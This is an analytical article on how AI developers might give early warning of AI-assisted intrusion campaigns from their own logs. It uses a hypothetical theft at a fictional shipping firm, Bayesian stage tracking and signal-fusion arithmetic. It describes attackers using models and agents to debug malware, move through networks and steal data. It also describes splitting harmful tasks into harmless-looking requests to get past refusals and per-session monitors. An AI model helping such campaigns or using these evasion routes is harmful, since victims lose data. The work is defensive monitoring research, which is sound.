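# Early warning of AI-assisted cyber intrusion campaigns from developers' own observations

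## What a developer can see of an intrusion, and what counts as early warning

An intrusion campaign is a series of linked actions by which one attacker enters, moves through and exploits the computer systems of one or more victims. The attacker, or "threat actor", may be a lone criminal or a unit of a state intelligence service. Some attackers now use large language models for parts of the work. When a model runs on its developer's servers, as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini do, the developer can keep a record of the attacker's requests. Some requests come before any victim is harmed, so the record could in principle serve as an early warning. Its usefulness depends on how clearly the record shows a hostile purpose, how far the campaign has gone by then, and how quickly anyone can act.

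Developers began to publish such findings in February 2024. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI announced that, with Microsoft's help, it had closed the accounts of five groups tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly looked up public information, translated text and fixed errors in code. OpenAI said it published the findings because shared knowledge of misuse strengthens everyone's defences. That May, it also reported on propaganda in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). Google published an analysis in January 2025, which its Threat Intelligence Group updated in November, and Anthropic published *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) in April. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of accounts, including those used for scams and propaganda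 as well as intrusions.

The phrase "early warning" came from commentators as much as from the companies. Soon after Google's January 2025 analysis, the journalist Ryan Naraine argued in SecurityWeek's *Can AI Early Warning Systems Reboot the Threat Intel Industry?* that the large AI platforms were catching state hackers at the start of their campaigns. He reasoned that if professional hackers draft a phishing scheme with a model, the provider can flag the queries as they arrive and help others prepare. None of his examples gives dates for both the alarm and the harm that followed, so they don't show whether anyone was warned in time. Most of the public evidence also comes from the companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) bases its statement that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations on security analyses by AI companies.

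### One campaign from start to finish

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The scheme comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. For each stage, the study lists the uses of AI that Google's analysts have observed in real cases.

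Suppose a criminal working alone decides to steal the customer records of Marlow Freight, a shipping firm. On Monday 2 March 2026 he starts with reconnaissance, the study of the target. He collects staff names from public pages, finds out which remote-access product the firm uses and reads about its known flaws. A model can do most of this for him, and his requests resemble ordinary web searches. On Wednesday he turns to weaponization, or tool building. His program for copying saved passwords out of a web browser keeps crashing, so he pastes the faulty part into a chat and asks for a fix. Rodriguez and colleagues list similar real requests for these two stages, including research on particular published vulnerabilities and help with adding encryption to existing malware.

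At 11:00 on Monday 9 March the attacker sends an accounts clerk an e-mail with an attachment that looks like a customs form (delivery). A model has polished the e-mail's English. The clerk opens the file and the hidden program runs (exploitation). The program then sets itself to run whenever the machine restarts (installation) and opens a channel through which the attacker can send it orders (command and control).

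That evening he connects an AI agent to the channel and tells it to map the firm's network. An agent is a model that can issue commands to other software and receive the results, usually for many steps without human input. Over the next three days the agent uses the clerk's password to get into one server, then another, and at 22:00 on Thursday 12 March it begins to copy the customer database to a machine abroad. The theft belongs to the last stage, actions on objectives, where real uses of AI include picking out sensitive documents from large stores of data.

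The seven stages are coarse. The agent's movement from server to server, which took up most of the campaign's last three days, has no stage of its own. Analysts who want finer detail use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour based on real incidents. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as initial access, movement inside a network or exfiltration (copying data out), and techniques, which are ways to pursue those aims, such as sending an e-mail with a malicious attachment.

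Microsoft has proposed additional ATT&CK categories for the use of language models, and OpenAI's investigators apply them. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) classifies questions about software flaws as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and help with debugging as "LLM-aided development". These labels describe the kind of help an attacker sought, but they give only a rough idea of how far along the campaign was, because an attacker may debug a tool in the first week or the tenth.

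### What the developer's records contain

In the Marlow Freight case the developer would hold several kinds of record:

- **Prompts and outputs:** everything the attacker typed or pasted, including the code of his password stealer, and the model's replies.
- **Tool calls and their results:** each command the agent issued, with the text that the firm's machines sent back.
- **Account data:** the e-mail address from sign-up, the language of the prompts, the hours of activity. The investigators behind OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) matched one cluster of accounts to a known hacking group partly because someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an address that also appeared in a ChatGPT registration.
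- **Payment and network data:** billing details if the user pays, and the internet addresses from which he connects. In 2024 OpenAI found a cluster of accounts belonging to a suspected Chinese group because the accounts shared infrastructure with a phishing campaign.

Any of these can be misleading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's keys for an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who identified the attacker by the account's registered owner would have suspected the victim.

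Much of the campaign happens out of the developer's sight. The developer normally cannot see the attacker's other tools or the victim's network, and cannot tell what an attacker does with code copied out of a chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a user who debugged code for a surveillance tool, but investigators could not establish whether, how or where anyone had deployed it. Sometimes the only evidence of success is the attacker's own account. In the 2026 report of the same title, investigators estimated a scam network's takings mainly from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and they could not check those figures.

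Attackers also use more than one model. One Chinese-language cluster that OpenAI banned in 2025 had been researching what it could automate with DeepSeek, a rival model. Naraine raised the more serious problem that a group can run an openly available model on its own servers, in which case no developer has any record. Google can see somewhat more than its competitors because it owns Mandiant, which investigates breaches for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's casework as well as on Gemini.

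How much the developer sees depends heavily on whether the attacker only chats with a model or has it run commands as an agent. In a chat, he asks a question and does the rest elsewhere. His request for a fix to the password stealer leaves a fragment of code in the log and nothing about Marlow Freight. An agent needs the results of each command to choose the next one, so those results pass through the model as text. The log therefore contains the names of the firm's servers, lists of files, error messages and passwords that worked. An analyst can often tell from this where the attacker is in the network and what he has already taken.

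This kind of use has become prominent. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected those cases because they were notable and new, so the proportion among all misuse may be much lower. In 2024, OpenAI's investigators had found that threat actors most often used its models in an intermediate phase, after acquiring basics such as e-mail accounts and before releasing finished malware. Evidence from that phase comes early but is ambiguous, whereas an agent's log is far more explicit but much of it is recorded only once the attacker is inside the victim's network.

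### Hostility, stage and target

An analyst reviewing a suspicious account has to work out whether the user is hostile, what stage the campaign has reached, and who the target is. It helps to treat these questions separately, because the evidence may be strong for one and missing for another, and because they affect different decisions. Proof of hostility is enough to close an account, but the developer cannot warn a victim without knowing who the victim is. The stage determines how urgently the developer needs to respond.

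Two of OpenAI's cases illustrate the difference. In the first, users whom OpenAI tentatively linked to North Korea were debugging code that contained web addresses hosting malware. OpenAI did not name any intended victims. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now detect the files, so the finding could protect people OpenAI had never identified. In the second, an account that OpenAI linked to an Iranian group, based on an outside source's assessment, asked for a list of industrial routers commonly used in Jordan. That request suggests a target but gives almost no evidence of intent, since an equipment salesman might ask the same thing.

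Hostility is the hardest of the three to establish because so much security work is dual use, meaning that attackers and defenders both do it. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers study the target, write malicious attachments and move from server to server much as the thief did at Marlow Freight. The main difference is a contract that the model's developer cannot see. Students practise the same skills in "capture the flag" contests, where they break into systems built for the purpose. Attackers know this, and iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* warned of threat actors who pose as contestants. An agent's log does not remove the difficulty, because a practice network returns the same sort of text as a real one.

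Many requests are even more ordinary. OpenAI says a meaningful share of threat activity falls in a "gray zone" of tasks such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. Its models refused one Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so he asked for components that are harmless on their own and, OpenAI believes, assembled them elsewhere. Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests is called decomposition. It is especially hard to detect for a monitor that examines one session at a time. A session is a single conversation or agent run, and it normally starts without memory of earlier ones. OpenAI says it therefore looks at patterns of behaviour over time and gives less weight to isolated exchanges.

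The evidence that settles whether a user is hostile often comes from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources, alongside the company's own detection tools, as sources of its investigators' leads. Outside leads make a judgement more reliable, but the developer may lose its head start. If a partner noticed the attacker because his phishing e-mails had already gone out, the developer is confirming an attack that someone else saw first.

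### Lead time and error rates

Two quantities describe how early a warning is. Lead time is the time from the first alarm to the first serious harm to a victim. Usable lead time is what remains after people have checked the alarm, acted on it and reached the victim:

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

$$\text{usable lead time} = \text{lead time} - (d_{\text{check}} + d_{\text{act}} + d_{\text{reach}})$$

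Here each $t$ is a moment and each $d$ a delay. Either result can be negative.

Suppose the developer's monitor flags the thief's agent at 09:00 on Tuesday 10 March, and the copying of the database starts at 22:00 on Thursday. The lead time is 61 hours. An analyst needs 8 hours to read the account's history and confirm the alarm. The developer then takes 22 hours to close the account and approve the release of information to an outsider, by which time it is 15:00 on Wednesday. The log contains internal server names but no company name, so it takes another 45 hours to work out that the servers belong to Marlow Freight and find someone there who will take the call. The warning arrives at noon on Friday, after the customer records have been taken. The delays total 75 hours, so the usable lead time is 61 − 75 = −14 hours.

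The account was closed 31 hours before the theft. That alone might have saved the firm if the thief had depended on that one model, but in this example he finished the job with another. Something similar seems to have happened in a propaganda case that OpenAI reported in 2026. OpenAI's model refused to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the user's later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without the model's help.

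The result also depends on what counts as serious harm. If harm began when the clerk opened the attachment on Monday morning, the alarm came about 22 hours late and the lead time itself is negative. Published lead times are comparable only if they are measured against the same starting point for harm.

Real intrusions can leave much less time for a warning. Anthropic reports one breach in which bulk theft came only hours after first access, and another in which the attacker used a single stolen access token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. With the 75-hour delay from the Marlow Freight case, a developer would have to raise the alarm about attackers this fast during reconnaissance or tool building, when their requests are hardest to tell from innocent ones.

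A monitor that flags cases sooner usually has less evidence and makes more mistakes. Three rates measure its accuracy. Recall is the share of real cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 20 of 200 accounts are running campaigns and a monitor flags 24 accounts, 15 of them correctly, its recall is 15/20, or 75%, its precision is 15/24, or 62.5%, and its false-positive rate is 9/180, or 5%. On a real service, campaigns are far rarer than one account in ten, so the same recall and false-positive rate would give much lower precision. Recall is hard to measure outside an experiment because a developer cannot count the campaigns it never noticed.

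### Two approaches to warning

Both of the main approaches start from indicators, which are observable events that are more likely if a campaign is under way than if it is not. An ordered-stage method matches indicators to a sequence of stages to infer how far the campaign has advanced, and so how much time may be left. In the Marlow Freight case, the questions about the remote-access product would count as reconnaissance and the repair of the password stealer as tool building, so delivery would be the expected next step. But the method relies on attackers roughly following the sequence and on the developer seeing enough of it. If an attacker does reconnaissance with a search engine, the developer's log will not show that first step.

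Signal fusion combines several indicators or alerts into one score or decision, whatever their order. Code that reads browser passwords, a connection through a proxy, and a draft e-mail about a customs form are each weak evidence alone. If all three appear in one account within a week, in any order, the case for hostility is much stronger. The method can cope with missing stages and suits account-level monitoring, which judges one account's activity over many sessions together. A developer cannot tell from a high score alone whether the theft is a month away or already in progress.

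## Warning by ordered stages

Intelligence analysts began inferring an enemy's plans from lists of expected steps in the early Cold War, when the United States feared another surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. Lockheed Martin's version for computer networks followed in 2011. It relied on a fixed order of steps, although military analysts had by then stopped dividing their lists into time phases.

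### Indicator lists in military warning

Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 until 1980, describes the military method in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a condensed version of a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s. She writes that in about 1948 the intelligence agencies began to list actions the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Some items came from logic, since any army must supply its troops, move or alert them, and order the attack. Others came from the particular country's military doctrine or its actions in a recent crisis.

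Grabo uses "indicator" for a step that analysts expect the adversary to take, and "indication" for information that the adversary is taking it. In her view, even a major mobilisation might involve only a small fraction of the steps on a long indicator list, and intelligence collectors would observe an even smaller fraction. She says ticking off items has never produced a warning without someone's judgement about what they mean together.

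The agencies once sorted the items into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, so that observing a short-range item would mean an attack was close. They gave this up because it misled them. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for over three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army made all its preparations in a few days.

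Grabo concluded that analysts can often judge correctly whether an adversary is preparing to attack. They can judge less confidently whether the preparations are complete, and they are least reliable at predicting the date of the attack. In October 1969, US analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plaine des Jarres in Laos and forecast an offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to question it. The offensive came in mid-February 1970. A developer's estimate of a campaign's stage may likewise be good evidence of danger without reliably showing how much time is left to respond.

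### Breaking one link

The phrase "kill chain" comes from US military targeting doctrine, which describes an attack as a sequence of steps, from finding and tracking a target to assessing the damage. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, applied the idea to computer intrusions and defined the seven stages used in the Marlow Freight example. They argued that an intruder must complete every stage to reach his objective, so a defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. They objected to the usual practice of responding only after a break-in.

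Because the stages occur in a fixed order, analysts who detect an intrusion at one stage can also assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. For example, if a developer's log shows an agent sending orders to a program inside a company's network, the developer can infer that someone delivered the program, even if the log contains no trace of the e-mail that carried it.

The paper's main evidence is three attacks on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March, the attacker e-mailed five employees about an aerospace conference and attached a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet patched. A similar e-mail followed the next day. On 23 March the attacker changed nearly everything, including the sender's name, the recipients and the subject, and used a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the attacker connected to webmail from the same internet address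 as on 4 March, and the hidden program was identical to the earlier one. The defenders stopped all three attempts.

In this case, breaking one link stopped each attempt but did not end the campaign, and the attacker came back, once within a day. The case is also one company's account of its own success, without a count of the attacks it missed. Hutchins and colleagues expected attackers to return. They argue that persistent attackers reuse tools and addresses because replacing everything is expensive, and that each reuse gives the defender another chance. The CyberWire's *Current State of MITRE ATT&CK* notes that blocked attackers look for a way around the block, so a defender needs controls at several stages.

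A model developer has less control than Lockheed Martin, which controlled the mailboxes and could refuse delivery. Refusing to repair the thief's password stealer breaks a link in the attack chain only if he can't get it repaired elsewhere.

The developer has one advantage over victims, because it might see an attacker's research while it is going on. Reconnaissance and tool building happen mostly outside the victim's network, and victims often learn of them afterwards. Lockheed Martin's analysts discovered that the attacker had studied the conference organiser's website only because his decoy document was an exact copy of one published there. MITRE (2012), the research organisation behind ATT&CK, had already linked the kill chain to military warning by advising defenders to search open sources for "indicators and warning of intrusion attempts" at the reconnaissance stage.

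MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK's tactics as "unordered" and adds that a single intrusion may not include them all, because an attacker's aims change along the way. An analyst who uses ATT&CK labels therefore has to get the sequence from another source.

### From a list of stages to an estimate

An analyst using the method first chooses the stages and attaches indicators to each. In SANS's *Security Intelligence*, a member of the Lockheed Martin team writes that every stage of an intrusion has its own large set of indicators. The analyst then needs a rule for updating the estimate as evidence arrives and a threshold at which it triggers an alarm.

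Grabo discusses one such rule, Bayes' theorem. The analyst starts with odds on each hypothesis. For each new piece of evidence, he estimates how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another, and multiplies the odds by that ratio. When researchers later applied this method to the evidence from autumn 1950, it gave odds of 3 to 1 by mid-November that China would intervene in Korea on a large scale. For Cuba in 1962, the odds moved from more than 3 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles in mid-September to even in early October, a week before the missiles were discovered. Grabo cautions that the method tends to look better in such exercises than it would in a live crisis. She also suspects that analysts who dislike the resulting odds will adjust their ratios until they are comfortable with the result.

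Those hypotheses stay fixed while evidence accumulates, but a campaign moves from one stage to the next. A hidden Markov model accounts for this by using observations to estimate a changing state that nobody can observe directly. "Markov" means that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the present state, not on earlier ones. The standard version also assumes that each observation depends only on the state at that moment. We call this calculation the tracker to avoid confusion with language models.

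Suppose an account can be in one of three states: N (no campaign), P (preparing) or A (inside a victim's network). Each day's log shows the user building malware designed to evade detection, exploring a live internal network, or doing neither. These invented probabilities connect the states to the log:

| State | Builds evasive malware | Explores a live internal network | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
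| N: no campaign | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.985 |
| P: preparing | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| A: inside | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

At the start, the probability of N is 0.999 and that of P is 0.001. From one day to the next, an account in P moves to A with probability 0.2, so preparation lasts five days on average. Accounts in N and A stay where they are. If $b_{t-1}(r)$ is yesterday's probability of state $r$, $T_{rs}$ the chance of moving from $r$ to $s$, and $e_s(o_t)$ the chance that state $s$ produces today's observation, then

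$$b_t(s) \propto e_s(o_t)\sum_r b_{t-1}(r)\,T_{rs}.$$

The sum carries the accounts' state probabilities forward one day, and the factor in front adjusts them for the new evidence. Dividing by the total over all states makes the probabilities add up to 1. On day 1, the starting probabilities replace the sum.

Suppose that 999,000 of a million accounts are harmless and 1,000 are preparing an attack. If 9,990 of the harmless accounts and 500 of the attackers build evasive malware on day 1, an account that does so has a 500 in 10,490 chance, or about 5%, of belonging to a campaign.

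Overnight, 100 of those 500 attackers get inside a network. On day 2, about 100 of the 9,990 harmless accounts build malware again, along with 200 of the 400 attackers still preparing and 30 of the 100 inside. Of these 330 accounts, 230, or 70%, are campaigns. Another 40 attackers then get inside a network. On day 3, 45 of the remaining attackers explore a live network, and fewer than one harmless account is expected to do the same, so the probability of a campaign reaches 99%.

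| Day | Observation | No campaign | Preparing | Inside | Any campaign |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Malware | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 4.8% |
| 2 | Malware | 30.3% | 60.6% | 9.1% | 69.7% |
| 3 | Exploration | 1.1% | 7.0% | 91.9% | 98.9% |

With a threshold of 50%, the alarm comes on day 2, when the attacker is probably still preparing, and with a threshold of 95% it comes on day 3, when he has probably broken in. The later alarm may still come before the theft. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings succeed or fail by degrees, and a warning that comes too late to stop the break-in but prevents the theft is a good example.

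The earlier alarm flags 330 accounts, of which 100 are harmless. If a false alarm does harm $C$ and a justified one prevents harm $B$, raising the alarm at once is worthwhile when $p/(1-p) > C/B$, where $p$ is the probability of a campaign. Leaving aside the value of waiting for another day's evidence, a threshold of 95% then makes sense only if a false alarm does 19 times as much harm as a justified one prevents. That could be true of publicly accusing someone, but hardly of asking an analyst to read the account's history. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for reviewing an account and a higher one for closing it.

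Grabo likewise held that the seriousness of a warning depends on the possible consequences as well as the odds. People who wait for certainty may not even agree on what would count as certain. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes a meeting at which officers tried to define an unmistakable sign of coming war and were still arguing after more than 90 minutes.

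### Attackers who skip, repeat or overlap stages

An attacker who buys stolen passwords may be inside a network before he first uses the language model. The tracker starts with no accounts in A, so it is slow to detect him. If he explores a live network on each of the first three days, the estimates are 0.4%, 10% and 92%. Splitting the initial 0.001 equally between P and A allows for such attackers from the start. The same behaviour then gives 6% on day 1 and 88% on day 2, so an alarm set at 50% goes off a day sooner.

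Repetition is less of a problem, because the tracker already allows for some attackers building more malware after they get in. Hutchins and colleagues could also reply that their stages are ordered by dependency, since a program has to reach a machine before it can run there, however often the attacker improves it. Their argument does not require the attacker to finish building his tools before he sends the first e-mail.

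Overlapping intrusions are harder to handle, because a criminal may be studying one firm while he robs another, so his account has no single stage. The developer can track each target separately if it can identify the targets from the log, which is possible more often with an agent's log than with a chat.

Relaxing the order in these ways adds a probability for each additional route between states, and someone has to estimate it from a small number of known campaigns. Order is somewhat informative, though. If the exploration comes first and the two days of malware follow, the tracker's final probability of a campaign is 89% (odds of about 8 to 1) instead of 99% (about 90 to 1). A score that ignores order would be the same for both sequences.

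### Faster campaigns

The Lockheed Martin analysts described attackers who worked by hand and whose malware needed a person to direct it once it was in place. An agent can do much of that work on its own.

Suppose automation raises an attacker's daily chance of moving from preparation to being inside a network from 0.2 to 0.8. After two days of malware, the probability of a campaign is now 63%, so the alarm set at 50% still sounds on day 2. But if there is a campaign, the chance that the attacker is already inside by then has risen from 13% to 71%, so the alarm has lost most of its lead time.

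An agent that works quickly also produces evidence quickly, so the defenders can update the estimate after every command instead of every day. Faster updates don't shorten the human part of the response, which took 75 hours in the Marlow Freight example. A developer facing fast attackers would have to let software pause an account without waiting for an analyst. The developer could set the threshold for a pause fairly low, since a person can reverse one later, but each mistaken pause would interrupt legitimate work.

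### Attackers who use the model for one stage

Suppose a user builds evasive malware on days 1 and 2 and then asks only for help with ordinary office work, because he runs the attack with other tools. The tracker treats each day of ordinary requests as evidence against a campaign. Its estimated probability of a campaign drops from 70% on day 2 to 46% on day 3 and 25% on day 4, possibly while he is copying the victim's files.

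Grabo saw the same problem in military warning. Signs of an attack often became scarcer in the last days before it, so analysts who relied on the latest news could think the danger was passing. After the Soviet Union did not invade Czechoslovakia in early August 1968, US analysts began to emphasize its ability to invade less in their assessments, although that ability was still growing.

A better tracker would distinguish a day of harmless requests from a day without any. If the user doesn't log in, the developer learns little about his intentions, so the tracker can account for the passing of a day without treating the lack of requests as evidence. After one such day, the probability of a campaign stays at 70%, and the chance that the attacker is inside, if there is a campaign, rises from 13% to 30%. This keeps the estimate from falling just because the user is absent, but an attacker can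 still lower it by using the account for homework or recipes.

The developer can also act on the early stage without knowing what came next. Hutchins and colleagues advised defenders who block an e-mail to examine its attachment anyway, because it may contain tools that the attacker would have used later. A developer with a copy of the malware can pass its distinctive features to security companies, much as OpenAI did when it submitted malware addresses to a scanning service.

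### The penetration tester

The most damaging objection to the worked example is that the tracker treats each day of a harmless account's activity as independent. It uses a 1% chance that a harmless account builds evasive malware on any given day, so only 1% of 1% of these accounts would do so two days running. But a penetration tester who builds malware on Monday may well do it again on Tuesday, then explore a client's network on Wednesday.

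Suppose that testers hold 2% of the harmless accounts. Each builds evasive malware on half of all days and explores a live network on a quarter of them, while nobody else with a harmless account does either. The daily averages across harmless accounts are still 1% and 0.5%, exactly as in the original example, but the results are completely different:

| Evidence so far | Harmless accounts | Campaigns | Probability of a campaign |
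|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malware on day 1 | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| Malware on days 1 and 2 | 4,995 | 230 | 4.4% |
| Both, then exploration on day 3 | 1,249 | 45 | 3.5% |

The three days of observations that produced near certainty in the original calculation now leave the probability slightly lower than it was after day 1. An alarm set at 50% would never sound on this evidence. The original calculation wrongly counted the tester's second and third days as independent confirmation, when the tester's job explains the activity on all three days.

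Adding a fourth state for testers would let the tracker represent its uncertainty, but the developer would still need evidence that distinguishes testers from attackers, such as a verified employer or a target that confirms it ordered the test. Watching more of the same behaviour won't separate the two groups.

Lockheed Martin's approach offers another way to distinguish testers from criminals. Many of its indicators were highly specific, such as a particular internet address or the method an attacker used to encrypt files. A tester is unlikely to share those with a known criminal group, so a match is much stronger evidence of an attack than another day of malware activity. This works best against attackers whom someone has already investigated. Even then, Hutchins and colleagues warned, careless analysts could apply their indicators to benign activity.

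### Probabilities that have to come from real cases

All the probabilities in the example are invented, and small changes in them can change whether an alarm is justified. If 3% of harmless accounts built evasive malware each day instead of 1%, the probability of a campaign after two days of it would fall from 70% to 20%, even if the days were independent. The probability also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that are running a campaign. If the base rate were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the original 70% would fall to 19%.

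Developers would have to learn from their own records which stages appear in real accounts and how often harmless users do the same things. Only experiments or cases with known dates can show how early an alarm comes in practice. These figures cannot be worked out by reasoning about how an attack must proceed.

Grabo valued theory but thought analysts learned more from how an adversary behaved in a real crisis. She preferred to study crises that ended in war, because when a crisis faded away, nobody could be sure which preparations had been serious. A developer that closes suspicious accounts early has the same difficulty. Banning a user who is still building tools may prevent an attack, but the developer then can't learn whether the user would have attacked or how many days remained.

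## Warning by combining several signals

Observing more of the same behaviour won't help a developer tell a penetration tester from a criminal, so a developer who wants more certainty has to combine that behaviour with other kinds of evidence. Security researchers studied how to combine signals, known as signal fusion, long before anyone misused a language model, because the programs that monitor company networks for intruders raise far more alarms than people can investigate.

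### Why one signal rarely suffices

Monitoring tools record only the effects of an attacker's actions, mixed with identical effects from harmless activity, as Ou, Rajagopalan and Sakthivelmurugan point out in *A Practical Approach to Modeling Uncertainty in Intrusion Analysis*. A run of failed logins may come from an attacker guessing passwords or from an employee who forgot a password while on holiday. A detector that catches most attackers will also flag some employees, who far outnumber attackers.

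In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how the rarity of intrusions affects the share of a detector's flags that are right. He imagined a small office whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and assumed two intrusions a day that each affect ten records, so 20 of the day's records belong to an intrusion. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, it produces about 10 false flags, and two-thirds of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false flags, and only about 2% of its flags are right.

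Detecting more intrusions does little to raise the share of flags that are correct. With one false flag per 100,000 harmless records, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases that share only from 58% to 67%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. He also expected people to stop responding to alarms if too many were false. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false, though he knew of no similar experiments in computer security.

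The same arithmetic applies to a model developer's accounts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 accounts are used to run campaigns, and that a malware detector, which flags requests for code that evades security software, has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the campaign accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90/10,089, or 0.9%. If checking an account takes 8 hours, as it did in the Marlow Freight case, one analyst would need about 40 years to check every flagged account.

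### Adding a second signal

Now suppose the developer also has a proxy detector, which flags accounts that connect through services that hide a user's location. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 2%. If the two detectors are independent, a harmless account that sets off one is no more likely than other harmless accounts to set off the other, and the same is true of campaigns. Requiring both signals would then leave 72 campaigns and about 200 harmless accounts. Precision would rise to about 26%, and one analyst could check all the alarms in just over a year.

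The two detectors' false alarms are probably not independent, because penetration testers write evasive malware and may also hide where they are connecting from. If the proxy detector also flags half of the harmless accounts that the malware detector flags, about 5,000 harmless accounts remain and precision is only 1.4%.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Campaigns flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
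|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malware detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Proxy detector alone | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Both, if independent | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Both, if they share half of the malware detector's false alarms | 72 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| Either, if independent | 98 | 29,797 | 0.3% |

Dependence matters much more for false alarms than for recall. Given these recall rates, both detectors must flag between 70 and 80 of the 100 campaigns, but they could both flag anywhere from 0 to 9,999 harmless accounts. A developer who tests each detector separately therefore can't tell how well the pair will work.

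The developer can measure the overlap without knowing which accounts are harmless, because nearly all the flagged accounts are. If the detectors are independent, the proxy detector should fire on about 3% of the malware detector's alarms. If it fires on half of them, the two detectors' false alarms probably share a cause. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. Here, that analysis might show most of the shared false alarms come from testers.

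A second signal is useful when its false alarms have a different cause from the first signal's. For example, a student who writes malware for a course is probably no more likely than other students to pay with a stolen card. A very specific signal may be enough on its own. Suppose 5% of campaigns connect from an internet address that investigators have tied to a criminal group, and one harmless account in 100,000 does the same. Among 100 campaigns and 1 million harmless accounts, this signal would flag 5 campaigns and 10 harmless accounts, for a precision of 33%, but it would miss the other 95 campaigns.

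### The price of waiting for agreement

Requiring both signals misses 18 of the 90 campaigns that the malware detector finds. Accepting either signal finds 98 of the 100 campaigns, but produces almost three times as many false alarms as the malware detector alone.

Requiring signals to agree can also delay a warning. Suppose the thief in the Marlow Freight case sets off the malware detector at 14:00 on Wednesday 4 March, when he asks for a fix to his password stealer. His agent's exploration of the network sets off a second detector the following Tuesday. A rule that accepts either signal gives a lead time of 200 hours, while a rule that requires both gives the original 61 hours, which was too short for the response.

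However, the 200 hours of early warning would be less useful than they seem, because the developer would not yet know whom to warn. The thief would also be one of about 10,000 people flagged by the malware detector.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best length of time to wait before acting on an alarm. Few users are hackers, so someone who sets off an alarm may still be more likely to be a normal user than an attacker. The optimal policy is difficult to apply in many situations, so the study also tests a simpler, short-sighted version. In simulations, this version did better than several common policies, including acting after a set number of alarms. For a developer, the best wait would be shorter against a fast attacker, because each extra hour of observation uses up a larger share of the time left before the theft.

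### Rules, likelihood ratios and weighted sums

The simplest way to combine signals is a fixed rule, such as "both", "either" or "at least three of five". There are 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no detectors and 256 for three. Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008), in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, show how to choose among them with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often campaigns and harmless accounts produce a given combination of signals $y_1,\dots,y_n$:

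$$\ell(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\frac{P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid \text{campaign})}{P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid \text{harmless})}$$

Multiplying the odds of a campaign by this ratio gives the updated odds, as in the military examples of Bayes' theorem. Flagging accounts whose ratio is above a threshold catches as many campaigns as any rule can for the same false-positive rate.

In the example, an alarm from the malware detector has a ratio of 0.9/0.01, or 90, and one from the proxy detector has a ratio of 0.8/0.02, or 40. If the alarms are independent, the ratios multiply to 3,600. The starting odds are 1 to 9,999, so the updated odds are about 0.36 to 1, which is the same 26% probability as before. If the proxy detector also raises half of the malware detector's false alarms, its alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

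The ratio also helps when the detectors disagree. If the detectors are independent, a malware alarm without a proxy alarm has a ratio of about 18, and a proxy alarm without a malware alarm has a ratio of about 4, so analysts should read the malware-only cases first.

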